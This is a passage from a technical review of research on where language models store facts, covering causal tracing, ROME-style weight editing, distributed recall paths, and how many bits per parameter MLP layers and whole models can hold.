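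*From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which compares memory in brains and language models, also lists storing information, retrieving it and signalling familiarity as separate functions a neuron may contribute to.

The knowledge neurons in BERT and the entity cells in Qwen also occupy different positions. Dai and colleagues measured neurons where the model predicts the answer and found knowledge neurons mostly in the top layers, while the entity cells act at the entity's name, in the first few layers. Knowledge neurons help to produce "Ottawa" and entity cells help to recognise "Canada", but a fact is the connection between the two. Beckmann and Queloz describe an idealised layer where a single weight makes this kind of connection, from a "Golden Gate Bridge" neuron to an "in San Francisco" output. They add that features in real models rarely correspond to single neurons.

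Studies of recall in decoder models suggest that a fact depends on attention and on neurons in several layers, and these studies have not shown that any single neuron holds one. *ACE* (2025) examined how GPT-J and Qwen3-8B answer questions that require two or more facts. It describes "query neurons", which represent implicit subjects or parts of the final answer and activate interpretable "value neurons" at successive steps. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) summarises recent work in which several mechanisms, at the subject, the relation and the final token, each add part of the answer.

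## Does tracing or editing a fact show where it is stored?

Researchers have also looked for the connection between a subject and its answer in whole MLP layers, using two methods. Causal tracing damages a computation, restores parts of it and measures which parts bring back the right answer. Model editing changes a layer's weights and checks whether the model gives a new answer. Meng and colleagues used tracing to choose which layers to edit, and took the success of the edits as support for the tracing results. Later experiments cast doubt on whether the two methods test the same thing, and on whether either one shows where a fact is stored.

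### Tracing "Seattle"

When a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", causal tracing uses three kinds of run to find out which internal vectors matter for that answer.

1. **Clean run.** The model reads the prompt as usual, and the researcher saves the vectors at every token and layer. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923.
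2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which here are "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The noise hides which building the sentence is about, and the probability falls to 0.001.
3. **Restored run.** The noise stays, but the researcher puts back one saved vector $h$ at one token and layer. The model computes everything after that point normally.

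Repeating the restored run for every token and layer produces a map of indirect effects:

$$\mathrm{IE}(h)=P_{\text{restored }h}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

The restored vector can be the whole residual stream at that point, or only what an MLP or attention layer adds to it. A single layer usually adds too little to recover the answer, so researchers restore several neighbouring layers together, ten in the Space Needle example. A peak at one layer in an MLP trace therefore measures the effect of restoring a group of layers centred on it.

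### The last token of the subject

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. The vectors with the largest effects were at the last token of the prompt in the top layers and at the last token of the subject ("le" in the example) in the middle layers. The first location is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6.

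A restored vector might help because it already contains what the model needs for the answer, or because later MLP layers can still turn it into a vector that does. To distinguish these cases, Meng and colleagues restored a vector while keeping that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring vectors from the lowest layers then no longer helped, while vectors from higher layers kept most of their effect. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead did not produce this difference. Recall must therefore depend on something the middle MLP layers do to the subject's vector.

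Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers retrieve stored facts. In their hypothesis, each of these layers receives a vector that encodes the subject and adds properties of that subject stored in the layer, and attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

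The evidence also fits the processing account. Noise removes the subject's identity, so anything that restores it lets intact weights elsewhere supply the fact. In model B from the first section, tracing would show a strong effect at the layer that only identifies Michael Jordan, even though a later layer's weights supply "basketball". The experiment with fixed MLP outputs would not rule this out, because producing the fact also depends on identifying the subject.

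### Three steps of recall

In 2023, Geva, Bastings and colleagues described how the parts of a decoder model cooperate to recall a fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarise this account together with related work. Early attention layers first gather the parts of a name at its last token. Recall then proceeds in three steps:

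- **Enrichment.** Early MLP layers add attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token.
- **Passage of the relation.** Information about what the prompt asks, such as "is in the city of", moves to the last token of the prompt.
- **Extraction.** The last token uses this information to select the required attribute from the subject's vector, through attention.

In the Space Needle prompt, the subject comes before the words that refer to its city. Since a decoder model processes text from left to right, the subject's vector can't contain information about those words. Enrichment therefore has to supply the location regardless of which words follow, presumably along with other attributes.

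According to this account, a model can fail to recall a fact because it did not enrich the subject, because the relation did not reach the end of the prompt, or because extraction failed. Even if enrichment retrieves stored facts, it may not be the only step that does. Hochman and colleagues cite studies in which, when the relation came after the subject, deeper attention and MLP layers also supplied facts at the relation's tokens and at the end of the prompt.

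### Rewriting one association

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by using ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to insert one new association into the weights of one MLP layer. Let $k$ be the vector of the layer's neuron activations and $W$ the matrix whose columns are the neurons' value vectors, so that the layer's output is $Wk$. Meng and colleagues call $k$ a key, but unlike the key of a single neuron, it describes how the whole layer responds to an input.

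Suppose that $W$ already maps many keys $k_j$ to outputs $v_j$ with the smallest possible total squared error. If $K$ and $V$ are matrices that have these keys and outputs as their columns, and $C=KK^\top$, then $W$ satisfies

$$WC=VK^\top$$

The edited matrix $\hat W$ should keep the total error as small as possible while mapping the subject's key $k_*$ exactly to a new output $v_*$. This requirement adds a term with an unknown vector $\Lambda$:

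$$\hat WC=VK^\top+\Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $(\hat W-W)C=\Lambda k_*^\top$. Solving for $\hat W$, and choosing $\Lambda$ so that $\hat Wk_*=v_*$, gives

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The added matrix has rank one, so it can change the layer's output along only one direction, $v_*-Wk_*$. The size of the change depends on how closely the input's key matches $k_*$, and $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to activations that are large in ordinary text. Suppose a layer has two neurons with uncorrelated activations, whose average squared activations are 4 and 1. If $k_*=(1,1)$, an input with the key $(1,0)$ receives 20% of the change, and one with the key $(0,1)$ receives 80%. The edit is therefore more specific to the subject when its key includes activations that are rare elsewhere.

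Meng and colleagues compute $k_*$ by averaging the activations at the subject's last token over texts that place different random words before the subject. They estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text. They find $v_*$ by using gradient descent to search for a layer output that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after an edit places it in Paris.

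On a set of 10,000 factual statements, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the required answer in 99.8% of cases. But ordinary fine-tuning of one layer achieved 99.6%, so success on the edited statement does not depend on treating the layer as a memory. Fine-tuning's success rate fell to 47.2% on rephrased statements.

The derivation also isn't specific to MLP layers, because any matrix can serve as a memory in this sense. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same formula to linear transformations in Mamba, a non-transformer architecture. The formula shows how to write an association into a matrix, whether or not training used that matrix to store facts.

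### Traced layers and editable layers

If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, and editing works by replacing what that layer stores, edits should succeed best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect with the success of a ROME edit at each of nine layers. They measured success as the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved.

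At layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so edits were slightly less successful where the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside the layers that researchers usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in edit success they could predict:

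| Information used for the prediction | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures need some care because ROME almost always worked, which left little variation among facts for tracing to predict. Average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The last layer is probably an exception because no attention layer follows its MLP, so a change to the MLP's output at the subject's token can't reach the end of the prompt. Some of the edited layer's apparent importance may therefore reflect this limit rather than a difference in where facts are stored.

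However, the result did not depend on ROME's high success rate. Hase and colleagues also tried fine-tuning and a method that spreads an edit over several layers, and they varied the task:

| Task | Goal for "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" |
|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject |
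| Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" although noise hides the subject |

Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving over 40% unexplained. Adding the tracing effect explained at most a further 3.2%. The relationship was clearest when fine-tuning was used for fact forcing, the task most similar to tracing, but tracing still explained only about 3% more. Erasure is the most relevant task for the storage account, because one would expect it to work best on the weights that hold the fact, but tracing did not usefully predict its success either.

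Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where the model's vectors carry information about a fact, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. Meng and colleagues similarly conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. If this conjecture is right, an edit should work in many layers regardless of where the original fact is stored, so a successful edit can't confirm that tracing found the layer that stores it.

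### Rewording the prompt

Rewording a prompt can also change which layer a trace points to. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, an interactive tool for comparing editing methods, traced several versions of the same facts in GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Layer with the largest effect |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
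| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

The words around the subject can affect the trace. If one layer's weights held the Eiffel Tower's location, that layer should be the same however the sentence is worded. In the two prompts that end in "downtown", "Seattle" was already among the ten most likely tokens by layer 3, probably because the model associates it with "downtown". When Benz and colleagues moved "downtown" elsewhere, "Seattle" no longer appeared so early.

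Benz and colleagues present these examples as exploratory and note that the traces usually pointed to a similar region of the model. The results are therefore compatible with Meng and colleagues' average pattern, but they are a reason not to treat the peak for one prompt as the location of a fact.

### Pathways that the model does not normally use

An intervention can also change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023 for patches that replace only the component of an activation vector along a chosen direction, and connected it to rank-one edits.

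Suppose a model has to name the country a landmark is in, and two of a layer's activations are $p$ and $q$. The activation $p$ is 1 for French landmarks and −1 for Italian ones, but later layers don't use it. They do use $q$, and a negative value makes the model more likely to answer "Italy". But $q$ is always 0 for landmarks, so the model must get the country from another layer.

A researcher now patches information from an Italian landmark into a run on a French one, but only along the diagonal direction in which $p$ and $q$ increase together:

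| Vector | $p$ | $q$ | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| French landmark | 1 | 0 | None |
| Italian landmark | −1 | 0 | None |
| French landmark after the patch | 0 | −1 | Favours "Italy" |

Patching along the diagonal direction turns the difference in $p$ into a value of $q$ that no landmark produces, so the patch's effect does not show that this direction represents the country. Replacing both activations with the Italian values would have changed nothing. Comparing a patch along one direction with a patch of the whole vector can therefore reveal the problem.

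Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that the definition of an illusion used by Makelov and colleagues also covers explanations that seem sound, and that the cases found in practice resulted from how the patches were trained and evaluated. A direction that a model uses may have a part that later layers ignore, so finding such a part does not by itself discredit the direction. Whether a patch is misleading depends on whether the values it creates also occur, and have the same effect, in ordinary runs.

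Standard causal tracing restores whole vectors saved from a real run, so it doesn't create values in quite this way. ROME is more likely to have this problem because it chooses $v_*$ by optimisation and does not require it to resemble anything the layer normally writes. Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that Elon Musk was born in Germany. In the original model, a token related to South Africa first appeared among the ten most likely at layer 39, and "South" became the most likely token at layer 42. After the edit, "Germany" was the most likely token by layer 24. The new answer evidently developed differently from the original, although we can't tell from one example how often this happens.

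### Several blocks and more than one route

Hochman and colleagues studied enrichment more closely by asking which transformer blocks must process a subject before the model can answer. They tested 2,000 prompts on each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 blocks, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German".

The *lock* operation shows how early the model can stop processing the name. It takes the vectors at the name's tokens after a chosen block and copies them into every higher block, so the name's representation stops changing. The researchers look for the earliest block after which they can do this and the model still answers "German". In the example, this is block 9.

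The *isolate* operation tests which earlier blocks are necessary. It uses a second prompt with a different answer, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". The researchers choose a path of blocks, then feed the embedding of Merkel's name into the first block on the path and each block's output into the next block on the path. The skipped blocks in between receive the vectors for Gates. If the model still outputs "German", processing Merkel's name did not require the skipped blocks.

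Hochman and colleagues start from the embedding and skip as many blocks as they can without changing the answer, then repeat the search from the block they have reached, which gives the primary path. In the example, jumping to block 5 fails but jumping to block 4 works, and the next successful jump leads to block 8. They then search again without requiring the path to end by the block found with *lock*, which often produces a deeper alternative path.

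| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last block needed, primary path (average) | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Last block needed, alternative path (average) | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Length of primary path, counting the embedding as one step (average) | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Length of alternative path (average) | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one block | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |

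The paths show that recall usually needs several blocks. Many paths skip blocks, but this is much more common in Qwen, and about two-thirds of Llama's primary paths used every block up to their end. For roughly a third of the prompts in each model, the researchers could join the beginning of the primary path to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer, which suggests that different sequences of blocks can do equivalent work.

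The vector at the end of a path was often not enough on its own. When Hochman and colleagues supplied it to all later blocks but used the vectors for Gates in all earlier ones, Llama failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. Later tokens may need information from the subject's vector at several depths. But the information about Gates also reaches those tokens, so some failures may come from conflicting rather than missing information.

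Hochman and colleagues conclude that knowledge is distributed across several layers and that it is misleading to think of facts as stored in specific MLP layers. Their experiments show that the computation is distributed, but not that the storage is. They say that a block on the path may extract part of the answer from its weights, prepare the subject's vector for extraction, or convert an extracted answer into a usable form. One block could therefore store the fact while the others prepare or convert it. The *isolate* operation also tests whole blocks, so it can't separate the effect of an MLP layer from that of attention.

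The alternative paths are stronger evidence against a single store, because the model can reach the same answer by routes that rely on different blocks. But these routes often share some blocks, and Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may never use the alternatives in an ordinary run. The depth of the paths also depends on the method. When the skipped blocks received an earlier vector for Merkel instead of the vectors for Gates, Llama's alternative paths ended at block 17.7 on average rather than 13.9, although their length hardly changed.

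These results could explain the mismatch between tracing and editing. If the subject's vector has to pass through several transformations, changing any of them can change the answer, as in the bottleneck argument. Hochman and colleagues suggest that edits succeed at these necessary steps whether or not the fact is stored there.

A simple version of that argument has less support. In this version, the model first identifies the subject and then looks up its attributes. The researchers tried to recover subjects' full names from the vectors along their paths, but succeeded for only 12.9% of primary paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. The model may not need to represent the name explicitly, or their method may have failed to decode it.

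### A traced peak can be a conduit

Masked diffusion language models provide another test. They learn to fill in masked tokens from the text on both sides, and they generate text by doing this over several steps. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) traced facts in one such model, LLaDA-8B, hiding the subject with mask tokens instead of adding noise. It reports each effect as the fraction of the lost probability that was recovered, so 1 means complete recovery.

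Traces of the subject's tokens had two peaks, one in layers 0 to 8 and one in layers 18 to 25. To find out how they were related, Guo and colleagues restored the vectors in one group of layers while holding those in the other group at their corrupted values:

| Layers restored | Layers held at corrupted values | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | None | 0.946 |
| 18–25 | None | 1.012 |
| 0–8 | 18–25 | 0.019 |
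| 18–25 | 0–8 | 1.012 |

They conclude that the early layers retrieve the fact and the late layers carry it towards the masked position, where the model has to give the answer. Restoring the late layers works because it supplies vectors that already contain the result of the early computation.

The contrast in the table is not enough to establish this. In any sequence of layers, damaging a later stage can block information from an earlier one, while damaging an earlier stage doesn't matter once a later one has been restored. The contrast could therefore appear even if the late layers added information of their own. Guo and colleagues got a more informative result when they restored only MLP outputs. The effect was 0.917 for the early layers but 0.207 for the late ones, so the late MLP layers contributed little new information.

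Even the early peak does not identify one layer as the store, because no single MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03. Restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 together had an effect of 0.781, and also restoring the attention output of layer 0 raised this to 0.943. That attention layer mainly gives the subject's tokens information about the relation, which is possible because the model can attend in both directions. The model's early MLP layers can therefore process the subject and the relation together, whereas a decoder model has to enrich the subject's representation first if the relation comes later in the prompt.

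*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared tracing and editing directly. In the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream, tracing pointed to the early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, as it did in matched decoder models. Two other methods, one based on gradients and one on removing MLP outputs, gave similar results, with correlations with tracing across layers between .90 and .98.

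Park and Jo then edited facts in each group of four neighbouring layers. In LLaDA, editing worked better in the groups with larger tracing effects, with a correlation of .98. In Dream the correlation was only .33, because editing still worked well in later layers where the tracing effects had declined. The localisation methods agreed with one another, so the low correlation in Dream is unlikely to be just a failure of tracing.

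Park and Jo found the high correlation in LLaDA by comparing averages across layers, using different sets of facts for tracing and editing. Hase and colleagues asked whether the trace for a particular fact predicted how well an edit of that fact would work. The two results are compatible because average tracing effects may indicate a good region for editing even when individual traces do not.

Tracing and editing can also point to different tokens. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model that Park and Jo tested, tracing effects were strongest at the subject's first token, but edits succeeded more often at the last token (91% of cases) than at the first (62%).

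### What a successful edit establishes

An edit such as ROME works only if the edited layer's activations distinguish the subject from other subjects, later layers can use the new output, and that output outweighs whatever the rest of the model contributes towards the old answer. An edit that changes one fact, works for different wordings and leaves other facts unchanged shows that the layer can hold a specific association and that its output can control the answer. It does not show that the old association was stored in that layer.

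In Model B, an edit to the first layer could make "Michael Jordan" produce the vector that identifies a baseball player. The later layer would then supply "baseball", although the weights that store sports had not changed. Jordan would probably also acquire the other player's team and shirt number, so testing related facts could expose the edit. But an optimiser might instead find a first-layer output that adds "baseball" directly and leaves Jordan's other attributes intact. Such an edit could pass every test of specificity without showing where the model had stored "basketball".

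The results support the choice of token better than the choice of layer. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the importance of the subject's last token, and that ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. We would also expect this from the three-step account of recall, in which the model assembles and enriches the subject's representation at that token.

A failed edit is ambiguous too. In the previous section, a model edited to name Rome as Canada's capital did not apply the fact in reverse. When Guo and colleagues wrote an association in each direction, correct answers to reversed questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream. Most of the improvement appeared only when the edit explicitly included the reverse direction. How far an edited fact generalises therefore depends partly on what the researcher writes into the weights.

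## How many facts can an MLP layer hold?

How many facts an MLP layer can hold depends on how many weights it has. MLP layers can be a model's main store of facts only if they have enough room. Some researchers construct MLP layers by formula and prove how many facts they can hold. Others train models on data whose information content they know exactly, then calculate how much of it the models retained.

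### The minimum number of parameters

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, define a fact set as a mapping $f$ from key vectors to value vectors. In their usage, a key is a whole input vector, such as the one for "France", and not the reading weights of one neuron. A value is the vector of an answer, such as "Paris". An MLP $g$ stores the set if its output for every key $k_i$ has a larger dot product with the correct value than with any other:

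$$g(k_i)\cdot v_{f(i)}>g(k_i)\cdot v_j\quad\text{for every }j\neq f(i)$$

A language model finds its most likely next token in the same way. The difference between the two sides is called the margin.

A counting argument gives the smallest number of parameters that could be enough. If each of $F$ keys can have any of $V$ answers, there are $V^F$ possible fact sets. A network with $W$ parameters of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bW}$ different settings, and it needs a separate setting for every fact set:

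$$2^{bW}\ge V^F\quad\Longrightarrow\quad W\ge\frac{F\log_2 V}{b}$$

With 1,024 keys and 1,024 possible answers, each fact carries 10 bits, so storing all 1,024 facts takes at least 640 16-bit parameters. If every key has its own answer, the minimum grows in proportion to $F\log F$, where $F$ is the number of facts. This bound applies to networks that can store any set of facts. A set with a pattern can need far fewer parameters. For example, if all the keys have the same answer, the MLP can give the same output for every input.

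### A fact-storing MLP without training

Garcia and colleagues show that a short formula comes close to this minimum:

$$\phi(x)=(Gx)\odot(Ax),\qquad B=\frac{v_{f(1)}\,\phi(k_1)^{\top}+\dots+v_{f(F)}\,\phi(k_F)^{\top}}{F},\qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x)=B\,\phi(x)$$

The matrices $A$ and $G$ contain random numbers, with one row for each of $m$ neurons, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. This is a gated MLP without the nonlinearity. Only $B$ depends on the facts. For an input $q$, the formula gives

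$$\mathrm{MLP}(q)=\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}v_{f(i)}\,\big(\phi(k_i)\cdot\phi(q)\big)$$

The output is therefore a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how similar the neurons' activations for its key are to their activations for the input. Memories that add up key-value products in this way are called Hebbian.

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to store the capitals of France and Italy. The keys are (1, 0) for France and (0, 1) for Italy, and the vectors for the capitals are perpendicular and have length 1. For simplicity, all the random weights are 1 or −1, and the example omits the factor $1/F$, which doesn't affect which answer scores highest.

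| Neuron | Activation for an input $(x_1, x_2)$ | France | Italy | Value vector (column of $B$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(x_1+x_2)(x_1+x_2)$ | 1 | 1 | Paris + Rome |
| 2 | $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)$ | 1 | −1 | Paris − Rome |

For France, the layer adds the two value vectors, which cancels "Rome" and leaves twice the vector for "Paris". For Italy, it subtracts the second from the first, which leaves twice the vector for "Rome". The layer has stored both facts, with each fact spread across both neurons.

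If we add Spain, with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the answer "Madrid", its activations are 1.96 and −0.28. The value vectors become Paris + Rome + 1.96 Madrid and Paris − Rome − 0.28 Madrid. The layer still gives the right answers for France and Spain, but its output for Italy is 2 Rome + 2.24 Madrid, so it answers "Madrid" instead of "Rome".

The error is interference caused by the overlap between Spain's key and Italy's. More neurons would correct it, because as their number grows, the similarity between two keys (suitably scaled) approaches the square of their dot product, which is 0.64 for Italy and Spain and 1 for Italy with itself. But more neurons can't remove the overlap. If another key with the answer "Madrid" overlapped with Italy's just as much, the two together would contribute 1.28, more than the 1 for "Rome", and the error would return.

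For keys and values that point in random directions, Garcia and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\text{smallest margin}\;\ge\;1-C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the vectors and $C$ is a constant. The 1 comes from the matching key and the other term from interference. Interference grows only with the square root of $F$ because the contributions of unrelated facts partly cancel. The logarithm allows for the worst pair of facts. The margin stays positive if $md$ is larger than a constant times $F\log F$. Since the layer has $3md$ weights, the number of weights it needs grows at the same rate as the theoretical minimum.

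Garcia and colleagues call this rate optimal, but their proof assumes the weights are exact real numbers. With limited precision, the construction needs more bits per weight as $d$ grows, so the total bits exceed the minimum by a logarithmic factor.

### How efficient the construction is in practice

An optimal growth rate can still come with a large constant factor. To measure that factor, Garcia and colleagues searched for the narrowest layer that stored every fact in random sets of up to 16,384 facts. They also tested two improved versions of the formula. One reduces interference between crowded keys by choosing $B$ by least squares, the same calculation that underlies ROME. The other also fits $A$ and $G$ to the facts by least squares.

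The fully fitted version needed about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent. An earlier construction, from *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the fitted version, although its theoretical capacity is also nearly proportional to its parameter count.

Vectors inside language models are not spread evenly in all directions, and facts take more parameters to store when their keys or values are crowded together. Garcia and colleagues recorded the inputs and outputs of a middle MLP layer in Qwen3-0.6B and used them as keys and values. The number of parameters that the least-squares version needed still grew roughly as $F\log F$ for sets of 512 to 16,384 pairs. This suggests that the geometry of real activations does not prevent efficient storage. The experiment does not show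 how Qwen's own layer works, because it used the layer's inputs and outputs but not its weights.

### Replacing the facts in a small transformer

In a transformer, the MLP's input comes from attention and rarely matches a stored key exactly, so a barely positive margin is not enough. Garcia, Liu and colleagues report in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* that the construction tolerates errors in the key up to about $\sqrt{d/(F\log F)}$, so a layer that stores more facts needs more accurate inputs.

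To test whether a transformer can use such a layer, Garcia and colleagues trained the attention layer of a one-layer transformer around a frozen MLP. They then swapped in an MLP with different facts and required the model to give the new answers without further training. Their fitted construction needed at most three times as many parameters as MLPs trained by gradient descent. They had to remove a residual connection and freeze two of the attention layer's matrices to stop attention from memorising the facts itself. In a more lenient test with only the original facts, the models held two to eight times as many facts, and the researchers attribute this increase to attention helping to store them.

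The same idea gives a method of editing. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 16,384 pairs of books and authors, with a frozen MLP for the facts and a small separate component for the wording of the sentences. To change some of the authors, they built a new MLP for the revised list and swapped it in. The table shows the results after they changed 10% of the facts:

| Method | New answers correct | Unedited facts still correct | Overall score |
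|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the MLP | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| AlphaEdit | 48.2% | 76.6% | 0.550 |
| MEMIT | 0.4% | 99.5% | 0.005 |
| ROME | 83.4% | 0.1% | 0.003 |

The overall score also counts answers to paraphrased prompts. Swapping raised the model's perplexity on other words by only 2%. The MLPs in this table were trained by gradient descent, but layers built by formula also scored above 0.98 in a separate test.

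Swapping had a large advantage in this comparison because it starts from a complete list of the facts and rebuilds the whole layer, while the other methods edit an existing one. The researchers had also decided in advance which part of the model would hold the facts. Nobody has a complete list of the facts in an ordinary language model, and replacing one of its MLP layers would remove whatever else the layer does.

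### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) made the best-known measurement of how much trained models store, in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography used randomly chosen sentence templates to give a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The employer determined the place of work. The other five attributes and a random pronoun together carry 47.6 bits per person.

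They counted the bits a model had learned from its loss on the names and attributes, ignoring the rest of the text:

$$R=\frac{N}{P}\left(\log_2 N_0+\log_2 S_0-\frac{p_1+p_2}{\ln 2}\right)$$

$P$ is the number of parameters, $N$ the number of people, $N_0$ the number of possible names and $S_0$ the number of possible combinations of attributes. The losses $p_1$ and $p_2$ are summed over the tokens of a name and of a person's attributes, respectively, then averaged over people. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts them to bits. A model scores 0 bits for a person's attributes if it guesses them at random and 47.6 bits if it predicts them perfectly. It gets partial credit for narrowing the possibilities. For example, narrowing a person's university from 300 candidates to two equally likely ones scores 7.2 of a possible 8.2 bits.

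When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, whatever their depth or width. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. The models could also use most of this knowledge. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the others, with some loss in models right at their capacity limit.

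At this rate, an MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, with 4.7 million weights, could store the attributes of nearly 200,000 of these people, if MLP weights hold as much as the average parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li extrapolate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. But their training data consisted almost entirely of facts worth learning. When seven-eighths of the text instead described other people who rarely recurred, the model's capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, with each useful fact seen 100 times in training.

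### Models with smaller MLP layers, or none

Allen-Zhu and Li also asked whether this capacity depends on MLP layers. They trained models whose MLP layers had a quarter of the usual width, and models with no MLP layers at all:

| MLP layers | Capacity per parameter, 1,000 exposures | Capacity per parameter, 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | About 2 bits | About 1 bit |
| A quarter of full size | Unchanged | Almost unchanged |
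| None | Unchanged | Lower by a factor of more than 1.5 |

They conclude that attention layers can also store knowledge. However, the table shows capacity per parameter, and MLP layers hold two-thirds of the weights in each block. Removing them from a model of fixed depth and width would therefore cut its total capacity by about two-thirds, leaving aside the embeddings. The lower figure at 100 exposures suggests that MLP layers also help a model learn facts faster. Gated MLPs reduced capacity by a factor of about 1.3 at 100 exposures, apparently because they are harder to train.

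These models never had full-size MLP layers, so they had to store the facts elsewhere. The result is not an ablation and doesn't show where an ordinary model stores its facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li also report that removing the last of $L$ transformer layers from a model near its limit could destroy much more than $1/L$ of its knowledge. They think this suggests that facts are spread across layers in a complex way, but they don't publish the details. The loss could also occur if the last layer converts information from earlier layers into a usable form, as in the bottleneck argument.

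### Why a later measurement is higher

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small GPT-2-style models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and there are no patterns that would let a model predict one sequence from another. A trained model can also serve as a compression program, because a token to which it gives probability $p$ needs only $-\log_2 p$ bits. The number of bits memorised is the difference between the original and compressed sizes:

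$$\text{bits memorised}=704\,N-\sum_{\text{tokens}}\left(-\log_2 p\right)$$

This total rose with the number of sequences $N$ until the model was full, and Morris and colleagues took the maximum as the model's capacity. This is a lower bound on the true capacity because training may not find the best possible weights. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorisation.

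The two studies measured different things:

| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Facts in varied English sentences | Random sequences, always in the same form |
| Bits counted | Names and attributes only | Every token |
| Exposure | 1,000 times per fact | About 20,000 times per sequence in a set of 100,000 |
| Result | About 2 bits per parameter | About 3.6 bits per parameter |

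A model trained on the biographies has to learn the sentence templates and recognise a fact in different wordings, and the parameters it uses for this add nothing to the measured number of bits. Longer training may also contribute to the difference, although Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that more than 1,000 exposures would help much. No experiment has separated these causes. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated their figure from the loss, and used quantisation (storing weights at lower precision) only to check that 8-bit weights hold as much as 16-bit ones. Morris and colleagues mistakenly say that the figure was estimated through quantisation.

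*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from their factual knowledge, combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The lower end is the better guide for facts expressed in ordinary language, because the higher figure comes from memorising random sequences word for word. Researchers still use the biography test, for example in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which studies models that run the same layers repeatedly.

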